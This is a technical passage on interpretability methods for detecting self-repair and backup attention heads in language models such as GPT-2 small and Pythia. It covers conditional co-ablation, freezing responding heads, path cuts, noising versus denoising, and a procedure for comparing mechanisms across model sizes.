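In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a loss of 0.28 logits from removing the three name movers, 0.30 from removing the eight documented backups, and 1.30 from removing all eleven. Adding the two separate losses therefore underestimates the joint loss by 0.72 logits. Random sets of heads of the same size showed no comparable excess, and removing the eleven heads changed the model's predictions on unrelated text only slightly.

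If the lists already exist, this takes three ablated runs per prompt. Components on neither list can still respond to the ablations. Ablating all eleven heads left about half of the original 2.57-logit lead for "Mary", so other components either were compensating or had already been contributing to that lead.

### Holding later heads fixed

Holding B at its output from the undamaged model stops it from responding to A's removal. That output is zero, so removing A now lowers the output by the full 2 logits. This method requires a list of heads to hold, one run to save their outputs, and one more run for each group held.

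Gupta and colleagues prevented heads in Pythia from responding by holding the heads' outputs fixed at the answer position only, and let everything later recalculate. As controls, they did the same to heads that had barely responded, and replaced undamaged outputs with identical copies, which should change nothing.

A large extra loss doesn't prove that the heads held fixed are backups. In GPT-2 small, holding the eight documented backups fixed added 0.57 logits to the loss. Holding eight heads whose outputs rose and fell with the name movers' added 1.97, although only three of them were documented backups. The other five may have included negative name movers. Holding those fixed keeps them suppressing "Mary" at full strength, when they would otherwise suppress it less. It is therefore worth holding suppressors and backups fixed separately as well as together.

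Researchers should also limit how much they hold fixed. If they fix every later component and the final normalisation, the loss equals the deficit by definition, so they cannot use it to tell which components responded.

### Cutting selected paths

A path cut, which Gupta and colleagues used in Pythia, removes the output of chosen source heads from the input to chosen later heads only. It tests what those later heads respond to, and each choice of later heads needs its own run.

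The cut blocks only the direct route from a name mover to a later head, so information can still pass through the heads and MLP layers between them. The backup heads in Pythia hardly responded to the cut, and a researcher who relied on it alone would have concluded that these models had no backups. Cutting the indirect routes too would be more conclusive, but the number of those routes multiplies with each layer in between.

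### Ranking heads by how much their importance grows

Joint ablation and response freezing need a list of suspected backups. Conditional co-ablation produces one. It starts from a set of primary heads $S$, a set of candidates and a few dozen prompts, and it doesn't need to know the right answers. For each candidate $u$, the researcher measures how much ablating it changes the output in the intact model, then how much it does so with the primary heads already missing. The score is the difference:

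$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S+u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_u).$$

Here $z_0$ is the intact model's list of logits for the whole vocabulary, and the other subscripts name what the researcher has ablated. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in that list:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts. The weight $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$, so $\mathcal{E}$ is a variance in which likely tokens count for more. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

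Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. With A missing, removing B lowers Mary's lead by 1.8, so $\mathcal{E}$ is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1.8^2$, or about 0.29. In the intact model, $\mathcal{E}$ is zero, so B's growth is 0.29. A head that adds 1 logit whether or not A is present has the same $\mathcal{E}$ in both conditions, so its growth is zero. The score therefore does not detect parallel contributors, however important they are.

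The case for measuring twice rests on a small constructed model. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are missing. Let $a_b$ be the activity of a backup $b$, and $w$ the change in the logits that either source can supply:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right]w.$$

While $q$ is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ does, so ablating $b$ changes nothing and the gradient with respect to its activity is zero. The same is true of an irrelevant head that doesn't appear in the equation, and that head can have the same activity as $b$ too. A score based only on activity, gradient and ablation effect therefore can't distinguish the two heads. Once $q$ is 0, the bracket equals $a_b$, so ablating $b$ removes $w$, while ablating the irrelevant head still does nothing.

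But real backups can be partly active, and the proof covers only facts about one head at a time. One method uses only the intact model and ranks heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers. This ranking separates the documented backups from other heads with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance.

GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads besides the three name movers. Scoring them takes 283 forward passes over the prompts, in addition to the undamaged pass. Each candidate needs two, and the remaining pass has only the name movers missing. Pairing every candidate with each name mover separately would take 567 passes and would miss effects that appear only when several name movers are gone. With 48 prompts on a single GPU, the procedure took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

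### How well the ranking works

Conditional co-ablation separated the documented backups in GPT-2 small from other heads with a score of 0.941. The best standard attribution method applied to the intact model, the corrected gradient estimate of Kramár and colleagues, scored 0.665. The difference between that method's estimates with and without the name movers scored 0.938, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions.

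The documented backups are an imperfect reference set, however. Only four of them are among the eight heads with the highest growth, and six are in the top twenty. Some of the undocumented heads may be responding too. Holding the top eight heads by growth fixed after removing the name movers caused a loss of 0.90 logits, more than holding the eight documented backups fixed did.

The direct contributions also suggest that the list of eight is incomplete. Removing the name movers took away 2.52 logits, but Mary's lead fell by 0.28. The documented backups contributed an extra 1.11 logits, about half of the difference. The contribution of the remaining 133 heads changed by slightly more, from lowering Mary's lead by 0.77 to raising it by 0.39. Some of that change is reduced suppression, because the 133 include the two negative name movers.

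The ranking depends on the researcher supplying the right primary heads. Its score fell to 0.40 when it was given wrong heads whose removal did equal damage. Adding wrong heads to the right set lowered the score gradually, to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four. Leaving out right heads did less harm, and a single name mover was enough for a score of 0.94. In a large model whose circuit is uncertain, starting with a few well-supported heads is therefore safer than starting with a long list.

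The team also tested whether adding the top eight heads from the ranking makes the known circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from the full model and from the circuit alone, and compared how much each lost. The gap was 0.47 logits for a circuit without backups, 0.30 with the documented backups, 0.24 with the top eight heads and 0.50 with eight random heads. But a smaller gap doesn't guarantee that the added heads are the right ones, because adding the eight heads with the largest effects in the damaged model narrowed it to 0.18, even though only one of them was a documented backup.

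The evidence is weaker outside this example. In twelve further tests, the team removed name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate-token heads, using three prompt formats for each. They checked whether heads with higher growth also did more repair, which they measured by holding one head fixed at a time. The rank correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only +0.123. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. With correlations this low, growth is useful for making a shortlist but is a weak predictor of how much any particular head repairs.

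In the eight models outside the GPT-2 family, removing the main induction heads together with the heads chosen by growth damaged copying 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as removing them with random heads. But the corrected gradient method, applied only to the intact models, did about as well, with an average factor across model families of 6.9, against 6.7 for conditional co-ablation. The test also scores methods by damage, which is a poor guide to whether they have found backups. In the team's own GPT-2 results, removing the heads that the gradient method chose did the most damage, although none of them was a documented backup.

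### Combining noising and denoising

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits in terms of three relations between a component and its inputs. In an AND relation, the component needs all of its inputs; in an OR relation, any one is enough; and in an ADDER relation, each input contributes its own amount. Noising and denoising respond to these relations differently.

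| Relation | Corrupt one input in a normal run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output lost | No change |
| OR | No change | Output restored |
| ADDER | Part of the output lost | Part of the output restored |

The researcher runs a circuit search once with noising and once with denoising, then compares the results. Connections that only the noising search finds belong to AND relations, those that only the denoising search finds belong to OR relations, and those that both find belong to ADDER relations. This requires two searches instead of one, but testing combinations of inputs directly quickly becomes impractical.

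The scheme also explains why a noising search can return a different circuit each time. The search can drop either input of an OR relation but must then keep the other, so the order of testing determines which one it keeps. A gradient estimate in the intact model finds neither input. Chen and colleagues report that OR relations in language models typically join several backup paths for one function, while AND relations join paths with different functions.

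Real heads only roughly behave like logic gates, and the classification depends on the two searches being equally strict. If the noising search keeps more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. A dormant backup is a harder problem because head B writes nothing on the normal prompt, so copying its output from that prompt into a corrupted run restores nothing. The scheme can also miss head A if B responds in proportion, because both tests then show a small effect.

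### Gradients that allow for compensation

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found a form of self-repair inside a single attention head in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. A head computes a score for each earlier position, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If "Mary" appeared at two earlier positions and the head gave each a weight of 0.5, removing either score would move its weight to the other position. The head would still copy "Mary", so both positions would look unimportant.

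The gradient has the same problem. Let $a_j$ be the score for position $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the rate at which the answer's logit $z$ changes with that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If all positions with substantial weight supply the same information, their $g$ values do not differ, so the gradient is close to zero. This is true even if removing all of those positions would change the answer.

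To correct this, Edin and colleagues compute the gradient with more even weights, leaving the forward pass unchanged. Positions with different information then get more weight, so the differences no longer cancel. The result approximates the effect of disturbing several scores at once. They chose this adjustment because it worked in experiments, and did not derive it from theory.

Two further changes deal with other distortions. One holds the normalisation scale constant, so that rescaling doesn't offset a component's contribution. The other halves the gradient estimate where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because the ordinary estimate counts the input's effect once through each factor. For example, if an input of 3 is multiplied separately by weights of 4 and 5, the product of the results is $12 \times 15 = 180$. Setting the input to zero removes 180,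 but the ordinary gradient estimate is 360.

The combined method scored best on a public circuit-finding benchmark with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It takes little more compute than ordinary attribution patching, so it suits large models. But it targets compensation within attention and normalisation, not backup heads in later layers, so Head B would still score zero, as it does with ordinary gradients.

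### Searching again after removing the circuit

Another approach is to find a circuit, delete it, and run a second full search on what remains. This can reveal dormant backups because the primary mechanism is missing.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tried it on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. They studied whether a model predicts a word for a person or for a thing next. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". Their score was the average logit of at least 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

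They ranked connections with a gradient method and kept the smallest set that, when restored in "flooded" prompts, recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two scores. This circuit contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and 7 to 13% in the other models. After they deleted it and searched again, the best new circuit in any model recovered less than 0.05% of the difference. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best new circuits recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%.

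Punzo and colleagues note that a backup might still exist if finding it required a different search objective, different data or many more connections. Their ablation results make a large, diffuse backup for the 20 connections less likely. With those connections disrupted, the whole remaining model kept only 1.4 to 5.6% of the difference, almost the same as the best new circuits. If a backup of any size had been working, the model should have kept more.

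The result is weaker evidence against backups for individual later steps. One of the most important connections carries the input into the first MLP layer, and the researchers disrupted connections by substituting the signal from the other prompt. Substituting the signal this early is close to changing "inspected" to "flooded" in the prompt. Later components then receive a coherent signal about the wrong verb, and even a good backup would use that verb. Disrupting only the later connections, one step at a time, would be a better test.

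The study also doesn't show that self-repair is rare in these models. It covers one behaviour, and the search used only prompts that the model handled correctly by a clear margin.

### Comparing two model sizes

Comparing a small model with a large one requires several of these methods, because each leaves open an explanation that can be tested with another. The following procedure uses the Mary-and-John task as an example.

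1. Identify the heads for each step in both undamaged models from their attention, what they copy and how they affect the next step. Record what share of Mary's lead the name movers supply.
2. Match the deficit. Remove name movers in order of direct contribution until both models have lost the same amount, scaling down the last head if removing all of it would go too far. Gupta and colleagues aimed for deficits of about 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7 logits, then measured them again on new prompts to check that they still matched.
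3. Report the direct and total effects, which here are the deficit and the output harm. Divide the repair between them into released suppression, changes in other components and rescaling.
4. Repeat the removal with the backups held fixed, then the suppressors, then both. Hold a similar number of unresponsive heads as a control.
5. Rank the remaining heads by growth, then remove the top ones alone and together with the name movers. Compare the results with random sets and check the damage on unrelated text.
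6. Repeat the tests with another type of ablation and check the dose in each model, since the same replacement can remove a signal in one and reverse it in the other. The growth ranking in GPT-2 small held up well here, scoring between 0.94 and 0.97 with four types of replacement.

For heads that act early, such as the S-inhibition heads, the researcher should match the change in the name movers' attention instead of the deficit.

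Matching the deficit makes the comparison of repair fair, but it can't show whether the mechanism persists. A loss of 0.5 logits can be nearly everything the name movers contribute in one model and only a small part of their contribution in another. Judging persistence requires measuring the name movers' full contribution in each undamaged model and the effect of removing all of them.

| Verdict | Original types of head in the larger model | What happens when the researcher removes them | Other evidence needed |
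|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Supply a similar share of the answer through the same steps | Harm may be small, but rises towards the deficit when the responding heads can't respond | Removing the responding heads alone doesn't improve the answer |
| Replacement | Supply little of the answer | Harm stays small even with later responses held fixed | Other components produce the answer through different steps |
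| Loss | Supply little of the answer | Harm stays small | The model no longer does the task reliably, and nothing else has taken over |

An ordinary ablation can give the same result whether a mechanism has persisted with strong backups or been replaced. Suppose the name movers supply 3 of the 4 logits in the small model's lead. In one large model they also supply 3 of 4. An ordinary ablation of them reduces the lead by 0.3 logits, but ablating them with the responding heads held fixed reduces it by 2.8. If the earlier steps match as well, the mechanism has persisted and has strong backups. In another large model the name movers supply only 0.3 of the 4 logits, and both ablations reduce the lead by 0.3. If different components supply the other 3.7 through different steps, the mechanism has been replaced.

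For persistence, removing the responding heads on their own rules out the possibility that they were cancelling the name movers' output all along.

Many results will fall between these verdicts. If the original types of head supply half of the answer and new components supply the rest, the mechanism has partly persisted, and the researcher should report the share. If the larger model still does the task but nobody can find the responsible components, the evidence does not show that the mechanism was replaced or that it was lost.
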